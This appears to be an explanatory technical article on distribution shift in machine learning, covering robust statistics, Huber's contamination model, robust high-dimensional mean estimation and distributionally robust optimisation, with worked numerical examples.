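# Robust statistics, distributionally robust optimisation and adversarial perturbations as models of distribution shift

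## Distribution shift and worst-case reasoning

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. In a well-known case, a model that estimated the incidence of flu from internet searches performed remarkably well in 2008 but predicted double the true incidence in 2013. Yao, Choi and colleagues recount this case in *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of data that change over the years.

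In one family of responses to distribution shift, the practitioner sets a limit on how far the data may change, searches for the most damaging change within that limit, and chooses a model that copes with it. Robust statistics, which grew out of Peter Huber's work in the 1960s, protects estimates against corrupted data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) protects a decision against a whole set of probability distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Adversarial training, developed in the 2010s, slightly alters the training inputs in whatever way most increases the model's errors.

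### Training, deployment and loss

In the standard setting, a model receives an input $x$, such as a chest X-ray, and predicts a label $y$, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The training data are pairs $(x,y)$ drawn from the training distribution $P$, and the pairs that arise in deployment are drawn from the deployment distribution $Q$. Distribution shift means that $P \neq Q$.

A loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how bad the prediction is for one pair, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss averages over all pairs, with each pair weighted by its probability:

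$$R_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

With the 0–1 loss, this is the probability of a mistake.

Nobody can compute $R_P(\theta)$ exactly, because nobody knows $P$. The practitioner has only a sample of $n$ pairs, and ordinary training minimises the average loss on that sample:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If the examples are independent draws from $P$, and there are enough of them given the model's flexibility, the average loss on the sample is close to the expected loss under $P$, but it may not be close to the expected loss under $Q$.

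### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y)$. The usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in how often inputs occur, $P(x)$, while $P(y|x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then runs at night. The images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

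Label shift is a change in how often labels occur, $P(y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(x|y)$, stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia predictor in August, on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the predictor flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

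Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, $P(y|x)$, and many papers call it a $Y|X$ shift. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of someone looking for a flat who follows a feed of property news. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant to this reader and articles on holiday homes are not. After buying a home, the reader starts to look for a holiday destination, and the labels swap although the feed stays the same.

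These boundaries are less clear than the definitions suggest. Suppose that a clinic's only input is whether the patient coughs, and that 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients do. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with a probability of about 0.9%; if 5% have it, the probability is about 32%. The rate of coughing within each group is the same in both cases, so this is label shift, but $P(y|x)$ has also changed. Lipton and colleagues use the example of a cough during an epidemic to show how the covariate-shift assumption can fail. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes the two shifts by the direction of causation. It reserves covariate shift for problems in which the inputs cause the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift for problems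 in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The published definitions of covariate shift that the paper collects are inconsistent. Some require $P(y|x)$ to stay the same, others do not mention it, and one requires it to change.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which both factors change at once, as rare and too hard to solve. Later work treats such shifts as normal. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have more of the kinds of people for whom the model was already less accurate, which is a covariate shift. Giving such people more weight in the West Virginia data may then be enough. Or people with the same recorded characteristics might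 have different chances of employment in the two states, which is a $Y|X$ shift. Reweighting cannot repair that, but new labels from Maryland or additional inputs might. To tell the two apart, Cai and colleagues compare the model's losses in the two states over the kinds of people found in both. A method designed for one kind of shift can therefore be of little use against another, even when the fall in accuracy looks the same.

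### From data generation to deployment

It also matters when the change happens. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, set out the life of a model as a sequence:

1. Some process generates data.
2. Errors may creep in while people measure and record those data.
3. The practitioner chooses a model on the basis of the resulting sample.
4. The model goes into use.

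A change can occur at the second step or between the third and the fourth. Contamination occurs at the second step. It corrupts a fraction of the training data but leaves the distribution of interest the same, as when clerks at the clinic mislabel some of the X-rays before August. Huber's contamination model is the classical description. Distribution shift, in the sense used here, occurs after the practitioner has made her choice, like the wave of pneumonia in January. She can try to undo contamination because the damage is already in the data when she chooses, but she has to commit herself before a distribution shift occurs.

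A model can also fail without a change at either point. If the sample is small, the model may fit random patterns in it and do badly on new data from the same distribution. Blanchet and colleagues group this overfitting with distribution shift because in both cases the mismatch appears only after the model is chosen.

### Choosing for the worst case

How should one choose a model before knowing $Q$? Minimax choice picks the model whose largest expected loss over a set of distributions is smallest:

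$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the distributions for which the practitioner prepares (Kuhn and colleagues call it an ambiguity set), and "sup" denotes the largest value over that set. Each candidate model is judged by its expected loss under the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ where it does worst, and the model with the smallest such loss is chosen. Its expected loss in deployment is guaranteed not to exceed this minimax value only if the deployment distribution lies in $\mathcal{U}$.

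The minimax choice depends on which distributions the uncertainty set contains. Suppose an office must choose between two spam filters. Filter A errs on 2% of ordinary messages and 30% of invoices, while filter B errs on 6% of both. Invoices make up 5% of the training mail, so A has an expected error of 3.4% against B's 6%, and ERM selects A. If the uncertainty set allows the share of invoices to rise to 10%, A's worst-case error is 4.8% and minimax also selects A. If the set allows a share of 20%, A's worst-case error is 7.6% and minimax selects B. But if the share then stays at 5%, the office has a 6% error rate when it could have had 3.4%. If spammers learn to imitate ordinary messages, the filters' error rates themselves change, and neither set covers this shift because both vary only the share of invoices.

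If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/n$ on each training example, minimax choice is ERM. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution, the worst one can put all its weight on the most damaging example, so only the loss on that example matters. Early work on DRO used sets between these extremes, fixing moments such as the mean and variance. But very different distributions can share the same moments, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, so these sets include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. Most recent work instead uses all distributions within a distance $r$, called the radius, of a reference distribution, usually the empirical one. The choice of distance determines which changes count as small.

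### Total variation, φ-divergence and Wasserstein distance

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)|.$$

The second form applies when one can list the outcomes $z$. Gibbs and Su, in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (2002), equivalently describe the total variation distance as the probability that a draw from $P$ differs from a draw from $Q$ when the draws are paired to agree as often as possible.

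A φ-divergence compares the distributions through the ratio of their probabilities:

$$D_\phi(Q,P) = \sum_z P(z)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\right).$$

Here $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$, so an outcome whose probability stays the same adds nothing. Choosing $\phi(s) = s\log s - s + 1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\phi(s) = (s-1)^2$ gives the χ²-divergence, and $\phi(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}|s-1|$ gives total variation again. The KL and χ² divergences are infinite whenever $Q$ gives some probability to an outcome that has none under $P$. Gao and Kleywegt, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), count this among the shortcomings of such divergences. For example, a KL uncertainty set around a sample of images, whatever its radius, contains only distributions over the images in that sample.

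The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\,[d(z,z')].$$

Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A plan $\gamma$ specifies how much sand moves from each place $z$ to each place $z'$, $d$ is the distance between them, and "inf" means the smallest total, over all plans, of the amount of sand multiplied by the distance it moves.

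A small example shows how total variation distance, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance differ. Suppose a sensor always reads 0 when new and always reads 0.1 after some wear. Each distribution is a point mass, with all its probability on one value. The probability of reading exactly 0 drops from 1 to 0, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. The KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.1, because all the mass moves by 0.1. For a coin whose chance of heads goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the total variation distance is half the sum of two differences of 0.1, which is 0.1. If tails counts as 0 and heads as 1, a tenth of the mass moves a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is also 0.1.

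| Change | Total variation | KL divergence | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass moves from 0 to 0.1 | 1 | infinite | 0.1 |
| Coin goes from 0.5 to 0.6 heads | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The sensor's total variation distance would also be 1 if the reading moved to 0.001 or to a million. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) shows the same pattern with a vertical line of points that slides sideways by θ. For any nonzero θ, the total variation distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which shrinks gradually to zero as the line slides back.

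Uncertainty sets inherit these differences. A total variation set of radius 0.1 around the original sensor excludes the slightly worn sensor but includes one that reads a million one time in ten. A Wasserstein set of the same radius includes the worn sensor and excludes the one that reads a million. It also includes a sensor that reads 10 one time in a hundred, because a rare large change can add as much to the average as a common small one. The Wasserstein distance also needs a sensible $d$, which is obvious for readings in degrees but may not exist for outcomes that are only names. *On the Random Sampling of Pairs, with Pedestrian examples* (2012), a paper on drawing socks, rejects the Wasserstein distance for that reason.

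### Sudden shift, gradual drift and attack

Changes in deployment also differ in how they come about. A sudden shift is a switch from one distribution to another, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. Gradual drift builds up in small steps, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In a deliberate attack, somebody changes the data to make the model fail. Both sensor examples come from Gama and colleagues, who call the slow kind "incremental" and reserve "gradual" for a period in which the data alternate between the old state and the new.

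Minimax choice fits the attack most naturally, because an attacker looks for the most damaging change within reach. Sensor wear is not chosen to cause harm, so it may do much less damage than the worst distribution at the same distance, though with enough time it may pass any radius the practitioner has set. It is an open question when preparing for the worst nearby distribution helps with such drift. The answer depends on whether the uncertainty set contains the change that occurs, and on how much accuracy the practitioner gives up to guard against the other distributions in the set.

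## Robust statistics: estimation from contaminated data

When measurement errors are exactly normal, no unbiased estimate of the true value has a smaller variance than the mean of the readings. Robust statistics began with the discovery that such results can fail when the errors are only approximately normal. George Box showed in 1953 that a standard test for comparing variances can give badly wrong results on moderately non-normal data. John Tukey followed in 1960 with a study of estimates, which Hampel (1973) summarises in *Robust Estimation*, a survey of the field's early years.

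Tukey mixed a standard normal distribution with a small fraction ε of readings from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation. At ε = 10%, the efficiency of the mean falls to about 70%, so the best estimator is as accurate with about 70 readings as the mean is with 100. The median does about as well as the mean there. A trimmed mean, which drops the largest 6% and the smallest 6% of the readings before averaging, has an efficiency above roughly 95% for every ε up to 10%.

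Measures of spread are even more fragile. In 1920 Ronald Fisher argued for the standard deviation over the mean absolute deviation, because the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient on normal data. In Tukey's mixture, fewer than two readings in a thousand (ε = 0.0018) from the wider distribution are enough to make the mean absolute deviation more efficient.

Real data are usually worse than that. Hampel collected reports of gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points and copying mistakes, and concluded that 5–10% of values are usually wrong. A spot check of medical data at one clinic found 8–12%. Hampel also reanalysed a textbook example of "normal" data, the extra hours that ten patients slept on one drug compared with another. Nine of the ten differences lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, while about a dozen robust estimates of quite different kinds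 fall between 1.24 and 1.40. The 95% confidence interval based on a 20% trimmed mean is about half as long as the one based on the mean.

Deleting outliers and taking the mean of the rest can fail if the rule for finding outliers uses the standard deviation, because outliers inflate it. The readings 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 60 have a mean of 18.3 and a standard deviation of 20.4, so the 60 lies only about two standard deviations from the mean. A rule that deletes readings more than three standard deviations away would keep it. Several outliers can also hide one another in this way, as Loh notes in *Short course on robust statistics* (2025). Deletion works well when the errors lie far from everything else, but in Tukey's later simulations it did considerably worse than other robust methods when the distribution had somewhat heavier flanks than the normal.

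### Huber's contamination model

In 1964 Peter Huber replaced Tukey's particular mixture with a general model. Each reading comes from the distribution of interest $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and from some other distribution $H$ with probability ε:

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon H.$$

The statistician assumes a value for ε but nothing about $H$. Every such $F$ lies within total variation distance ε of $P$. Some distributions within that distance do not have this form, because they give an event less than $1-\varepsilon$ times its probability under $P$, which $F$ cannot do.

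Suppose $P$ is normal with standard deviation 1 and we want to estimate its unknown centre. Huber considered estimators that choose $t$ to minimise $\sum_i \rho(x_i - t)$ for some loss function $\rho$. Squared loss gives the mean and absolute loss gives the median. The derivative $\psi = \rho'$ describes how strongly a reading pulls the estimate towards itself. Under squared loss, this pull grows without limit as the reading gets further from the estimate, while under absolute loss every reading pulls equally strongly.

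If $F$ is symmetric about the true centre, which we can put at 0, then for a large number $n$ of readings the variance of the estimate is close to $V(\psi,F)/n$, where

$$V(\psi, F) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_F[\psi(x)^2]}{\left(\mathbb{E}_F[\psi'(x)]\right)^2}.$$

For the mean, $V$ is the variance of a single reading, which a wide enough $H$ can make arbitrarily large. Huber asked which ψ minimises the worst-case $V$ over all symmetric $H$.

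### The least favourable distribution

To find the answer, we look for the contaminated distribution that is hardest for every estimator. For a distribution $F$ with density $f$, $V$ is at least $1/I(F)$ for every $\psi$, where $I(F) = \mathbb{E}_F[(f'/f)^2]$ is the Fisher information. Maximum likelihood, which uses $\psi = -f'/f$, attains this bound. The hardest, or least favourable, distribution is therefore the one with the least Fisher information.

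For a standard normal density φ, the ratio $-f'/f$ at $x$ is simply $x$, so readings in the tails contribute most to the information. Contamination can reduce it by flattening the tails until the ratio never exceeds some constant $k$. Loh gives the resulting density:

$$f_0(x) = \begin{cases} (1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(x), & |x| \le k,\\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(k)\,e^{-k(|x|-k)}, & |x| > k.\end{cases}$$

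In the middle this is the normal density scaled down by $1-\varepsilon$, with no contamination at all. Beyond $k$ the tails fall off exponentially, which is slower than the normal, and the excess over $(1-\varepsilon)\varphi(x)$ is the contamination. Since the whole density must integrate to 1, the excess must add up to exactly ε, and this fixes $k$:

$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k} - 2\Phi(-k) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

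where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The solution is about 1.95 for ε = 0.01, 1.40 for ε = 0.05 and 1.14 for ε = 0.10. As ε falls to zero, $k$ grows without limit and the estimator becomes the mean. As ε approaches 1, $k$ falls to zero and the estimator becomes the median.

Maximum likelihood for $f_0$ minimises the Huber loss, which is quadratic in the middle and linear in the tails:

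$$\rho(u) = \begin{cases} u^2/2, & |u| \le k,\\ k|u| - k^2/2, & |u| > k.\end{cases}$$

The pull of a reading grows with its distance up to $k$ and then stays at $k$.

This estimator is minimax. Under $f_0$ it is the maximum likelihood estimator, so no other ψ gives a smaller variance. No other symmetric contamination gives it a larger variance than $f_0$ does, because a contaminating reading increases $V$ most when it lies beyond $k$, where $\psi^2$ is at its maximum and $\psi'$ is zero, and in $f_0$ all the contamination lies there. The worst-case variance of any other estimator is therefore at least as large as this one's.

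The least favourable tails are only exponential because the hardest errors to deal with are those that could plausibly be good readings. Much more distant readings would have no more influence on the Huber estimator, and some other estimator could reject them.

The following values of $V$ show what this protection costs when the data are clean:

| Estimator | Clean normal data | Worst symmetric contamination, ε = 0.05 |
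|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | unbounded |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.74 |
| Huber, $k = 1.40$ | 1.05 | 1.26 |

The Huber estimator gives up about 5% in variance on clean data for a guarantee that the mean cannot offer at any price.

With $k = 1.5$ and a scale of 1, the reading of 60 among the six above contributes the maximum of 1.5. The other five readings must balance it, so $(50 - 5t) + 1.5 = 0$ and $t = 10.3$. The median is 10.05. If the last reading were 600, the mean would rise from 18.3 to 108.3, but the other two estimates would not change.

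The estimate depends on the scale, because $k$ is measured in standard deviations of the good readings. If the statistician used the standard deviation of all six readings, 20.4, the outlier's pull would be capped at 30.6 and the Huber estimate would be 16.1. In practice she also needs a robust estimate of scale, such as the median distance of the readings from their median, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation on normal data. This gives a scale of 0.22 and a Huber estimate of 10.07.

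### One-sided errors

The variance calculation assumes the errors fall evenly on both sides. If they all fall on one side, the estimate is biased, and collecting more data does not remove the bias. If every contaminated reading lies far to the right, the median $b$ of the mixture satisfies $(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(b) = 1/2$. For ε = 0.05, this median is 0.066 standard deviations too high, whereas the mean of 10,000 clean readings would have a standard error of only 0.01 standard deviations.

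The median is the best choice against bias. When two normal distributions have centres $2b$ apart, contaminating each on the side facing the other can make the two mixtures identical. No amount of data can then reveal which centre is the true one, so every estimator is off by at least $b$ in one of the two cases. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (2025) notes more generally that under Huber's model the error always stays above some positive function of the fraction of outliers.

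So the estimator that minimises variance is not the one that minimises bias. In *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar allow asymmetric contamination and minimise a combination of variance and bias, which gives the shortest confidence intervals that keep their coverage in the worst case.

### Influence function and breakdown point

Huber's solution relies on the convenient form of the normal density. Frank Hampel, in his 1968 thesis, developed tools for judging almost any estimator. The influence function measures how much the estimate moves when one adds a tiny fraction $t$ of readings at the value $x$:

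$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F) = \lim_{t\to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{t}.$$

Here $T(F)$ is the value of the estimator for the distribution $F$, and $\delta_x$ puts all its probability on $x$. For the mean, the influence function is $x - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $F$, so a single reading can have unlimited influence. For the median $m$, it is $\pm 1/(2f(m))$, positive when $x$ is above $m$ and negative when $x$ is below. On standard normal data that is ±1.25, however far away the reading is. For the Huber estimator with $k = 1.40$, the influence rises linearly and then levels off at 1.67.

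These numbers let us estimate the damage from a small amount of contamination. Five per cent of readings far to the right should move the median by about 0.05 × 1.25 = 0.063, close to the exact 0.066. For a well-behaved estimator, the variance $V$ is the average of the square of the influence function. Hampel looked for the estimator with the smallest variance on clean data among those whose influence stays below a given bound. For normal data this is again the Huber estimator.

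He also proposed estimators whose ψ returns smoothly to zero, so that very distant readings have no influence. A large simulation study at Princeton in 1971 compared about 70 estimators under about 20 distributions. Huber estimators and trimmed means did well, but they were less efficient than estimators of this kind when the data contained very distant outliers.

The influence function describes the effect of small amounts of contamination. The breakdown point is the largest fraction of readings that can be replaced with arbitrary values while the estimate stays bounded. The mean has a breakdown point of 0, because one bad reading can move it arbitrarily far. The median's breakdown point approaches 1/2 in large samples. With six readings, the median stays bounded if two are bad, but three bad readings can move it arbitrarily far. A mean that trims a fraction α from each end has a breakdown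 point of α.

An estimator with a high breakdown point can still be inaccurate. If 40% of the readings lie far to the right, the median remains finite but is off by almost one standard deviation. Loh repeats a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and colleagues that predictions from the influence function are quite accurate for contamination up to about a quarter of the breakdown point, and usable up to about half.

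Regression, in which a model predicts $y$ from inputs $x$, is also vulnerable to extreme inputs. An example's influence on the fitted model is the product of two factors, one for the size of its prediction error and one for how unusual its inputs are. The Huber loss limits only the first factor, so an example with extreme inputs can still have a large influence. Limiting that influence requires giving such examples less weight as well.

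### Robust means in many dimensions

Estimating the average of a set of 100-by-100-pixel images requires a robust mean for each of the 10,000 pixels, rather than the single one needed for temperature. Suppose that the clean points follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, with independent coordinates of variance 1. One obvious method, taking the median of each coordinate separately, has an error that grows with the dimension, because the same 5% of points can be extreme in every coordinate at once. This can shift each median by 0.066, so by Pythagoras the total error can reach $0.066\sqrt{d}$, or 0.66 in 100 dimensions and 6.6 in 10,000.

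The error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, also grows as $\sqrt{d}$. Tukey's median avoids this growth. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any flat surface through it leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. Loh shows that its error is of order $\varepsilon + \sqrt{d/n}$, so the part due to contamination does not grow with the dimension. But computing it takes on the order of $n^{d-1}$ steps, which is $10^{18}$ for 100 points in 10 dimensions.

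Deleting distant points does not solve the problem either. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical clean point lies about $\sqrt{d} = 100$ from the centre, because many small deviations add up. An adversary can place 5% of the points at that distance, all in one direction. They shift the mean by 5, even though none of them is unusually far from the centre.

They do leave a trace, however. Clean points have a variance of 1 in every direction, while the mixture has a variance of about 476 in the direction of the bad points. Two groups independently turned this observation into fast algorithms in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, use it as a filter:

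1. Delete the points that are obviously too far away.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1. If the difference is at most of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean in that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more points than a normal distribution allows, delete those points and return to step 2.

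Once the variance looks normal, the mean is reliable, because bad points that shift the mean also increase the variance. To shift the mean by δ in some direction, a fraction ε of bad points must lie about $\delta/\varepsilon$ away on average, which adds roughly $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2 = \delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance in that direction. If the excess variance is at most of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, then δ is at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, whatever the dimension. The full proof must also show that the filter deletes very few good points and that losing them does little harm.

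The test works because the clean data are known to have variance 1 in every direction. Otherwise, a large variance might come from the clean data instead of the contamination. Diakonikolas and colleagues also handle normal data with an unknown covariance, but the number of points required then grows roughly as $d^2$ instead of $d$.

Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, use the covariance to divide the space. The direction of greatest variance may not show how the bad points affect the mean, because an adversary can place a few points far out on both sides of the centre, which creates a large variance without shifting the mean, and put the points that do shift it in another direction. Once distant points are removed, however, the adversary can no longer inflate the variance in half of all directions at once. The algorithm therefore splits the space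 into a half with larger variances and a half with smaller ones. It uses the ordinary mean in the low-variance half, where the mean is accurate enough, and repeats the procedure in the high-variance half. This halves the number of dimensions each time until only one is left, and there the algorithm takes the median.

For normal data with equal variance in every direction, the error of this method grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log d}$, which is slightly worse than the filter's. But a version of it works for any distribution with bounded fourth moments. For small $\varepsilon$, that version's error grows as $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ if the variance is equal in every direction, and as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ otherwise. The method took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions.

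### An adversary who sees the sample

In Huber's model, readings are corrupted at random, and $H$ is fixed before the sample is drawn. A stronger adversary sees the sample first and then replaces a fraction ε of it with arbitrary values. The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues also works against this adversary.

This adversary can do more harm because he can also choose which good readings to remove. If he deletes the 50 lowest of 1,000 normal readings and adds 50 very high ones, the median moves to the original 550th reading, about 0.126 standard deviations too high. That is almost twice the 0.066 that Huber's model allows. Seeing the sample gives him little advantage here, because an adversary who can only change the underlying distribution, by at most 0.05 in total variation, can shift the median nearly as far by moving the lowest 5% of the distribution to very high values.

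Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that more data can always neutralise the advantage an adversary gains from seeing the sample. The statistician collects a much larger sample and runs her original method on a random part of it. The adversary sees every point but cannot know which ones she will use, so he can do little better than an adversary who chose his corruptions without seeing the sample. The theorem pairs each adversary with a blind one who can make the same kinds of change, so it does not equate Huber's adversary, who can only add points, with one who can also delete them.

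The extra data may be considerable. Where the original method needs $n$ points, the general proof requires on the order of $n^4$, with further factors for the required precision and the number of possible changes to each point. Some increase is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant cite a result that testing whether a normal distribution has mean zero takes roughly $n^{4/3}$ points against an adversary who sees the sample before adding points, if it takes $n$ against one who adds them without seeing it. For $n = 1{,}000$, the increase is to about 10,000 points.

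The usual test for choosing between two fully specified distributions takes the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each reading and multiplies these ratios together. Huber's version clips each ratio between an upper and a lower bound, so that no single reading can decide the result. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that this clipped test also works against an adversary who sees the sample.

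Estimators can also tolerate more contamination when the adversary is weaker. When more than half of the points are arbitrary, no method can guarantee a single good estimate, because the bad points can look like a complete data set with a different centre. But *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) points out that in linear regression, the estimate can converge to the truth even when most labels are wrong, if the label errors are independent of the inputs.

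### A fixed target and a damaged record

All these methods, even those for the strongest adversary, estimate a property of $P$, the distribution that produced the good readings, and treat everything else in the data as corruption. Hampel warned that this is sometimes wrong even when nothing changes over time. In a survey of incomes, a few very large values may be correct, and someone who wants the average income must count them in full. A robust estimate would describe most of the population but leave out much of the total income.

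The same question arises when data arrive over time. Suppose the six readings are temperatures in a tank. If the 60 is a recording error, 10.3 is a sensible estimate of the current temperature and a sensible forecast. If the heater has jammed, the 60 is the only reading close to the temperatures that follow, and the Huber estimator has limited its influence because it is far from the other five. It is impossible to tell which happened from these six readings alone, but later readings can show it. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) studies how to detect a real change in a stream of data that also contains corrupted readings.

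Huber's model cannot represent the jammed heater because it holds $P$ fixed, whereas distributionally robust optimisation allows $P$ itself to change.

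## Distributionally robust optimisation by reweighting the data

Distributionally robust optimisation began with a stock-keeping problem. A newsvendor has to order copies of a paper before he knows how many customers will come. Each copy costs him $c$, each unsold copy costs a further $p$, and each customer he turns away costs $t$. In 1958 Herbert Scarf assumed that the newsvendor knows the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of demand but nothing else about its distribution. He looked for the order θ with the smallest expected cost under the worst distribution that has this mean and standard deviation. Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, write his solution as

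$$\theta = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{t-c}{p+c}} - \sqrt{\frac{p+c}{t-c}}\right).$$

In one of their examples, μ is 900, σ is 122, and the costs are $c = 1$, $p = 10.10$ and $t = 15.20$. Scarf's rule gives an order of 915 copies, close to the 919 that would be best if demand were normal. But the distribution it guards against allows only two values of demand, 792 with a probability of 56% and 1,038 with a probability of 44%. Zhu and colleagues call the rule quite pessimistic and prefer to limit the ratio between the newsvendor's expected cost and what it would be if he knew the distribution. For every distribution with this mean and standard deviation, an order of 910 copies keeps his expected cost within 30% of that ideal, while Scarf's order could put it 33% above.

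Scarf's problem is a case of minimax choice in which the order quantity corresponds to the model's parameters and the demand to the pair $(x,y)$.

Economists arrived at the same rule by studying how people choose. In a 1961 thought experiment, Daniel Ellsberg offered a bet on either of two urns, one with 50 red and 50 blue balls and one with an unknown mixture. Many people prefer the known urn, even though the other might offer better odds. In Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 theory, such people judge each bet by its worst expected value over a set of distributions. Kuhn and colleagues count it among the foundations of DRO. The theory describes a preference and gives no reason to expect the worst distribution to occur.

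Scarf's approach was called minimax stochastic optimisation until Delage and Ye introduced the term "distributionally robust optimisation", according to *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022). Scarf assumed that the mean and variance were known, but in practice people estimate them from data. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, Delage and Ye (2010) derived a region that contains the true mean and covariance with high probability, and included in the uncertainty set every distribution whose mean and covariance lie in that region. They showed that the problem can still be solved efficiently for a wide range of cost functions, and tested the method on choosing a portfolio of shares.

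More data would make the newsvendor more certain of the numbers 900 and 122, but his set would always include the two-valued distribution. A set defined by distance from the empirical distribution can exclude that distribution, because the radius can shrink as data accumulate. Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced such sets in 2013, using φ-divergences.

### An adversary with a budget

Suppose a model has losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ on the training examples. ERM counts every example once. In DRO with a φ-divergence, an imaginary adversary makes example $i$ count $w_i$ times instead, and picks the weights that solve

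$$\max_{w}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_i\ge 0,\quad \frac1n\sum_i w_i = 1,\quad \frac1n\sum_i \phi(w_i)\le r.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the ratio of the new probability of example $i$ to its old probability $1/n$, so the last condition keeps the new distribution within φ-divergence $r$ of the empirical one. A weight of 1 adds nothing to the divergence, and a weight further from 1 adds more, so the radius $r$ limits how much the adversary can reweight the data. Training alternates between finding the worst weights for the current model and updating the model to reduce the weighted loss.

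Take ten examples, eight with a loss of 0.1, one with a loss of 1.0 and one with a loss of 3.0. Their mean is 0.48 and their standard deviation $s$ is 0.88. With the χ²-divergence, $\phi(w) = (w-1)^2$, the adversary chooses these weights:

| Radius $r$ | Weight of each 0.1 | Weight of the 1.0 | Weight of the 3.0 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.29 | 2.43 | 0.92 |
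| 1 | 0.57 | 1.59 | 3.86 | 1.36 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.00 |

The middle rows follow a simple rule. The adversary raises each weight in proportion to how far the loss lies above the mean $\bar\ell$, and the worst-case loss is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation:

$$w_i = 1 + \sqrt r\,\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \bar\ell + \sqrt r\, s.$$

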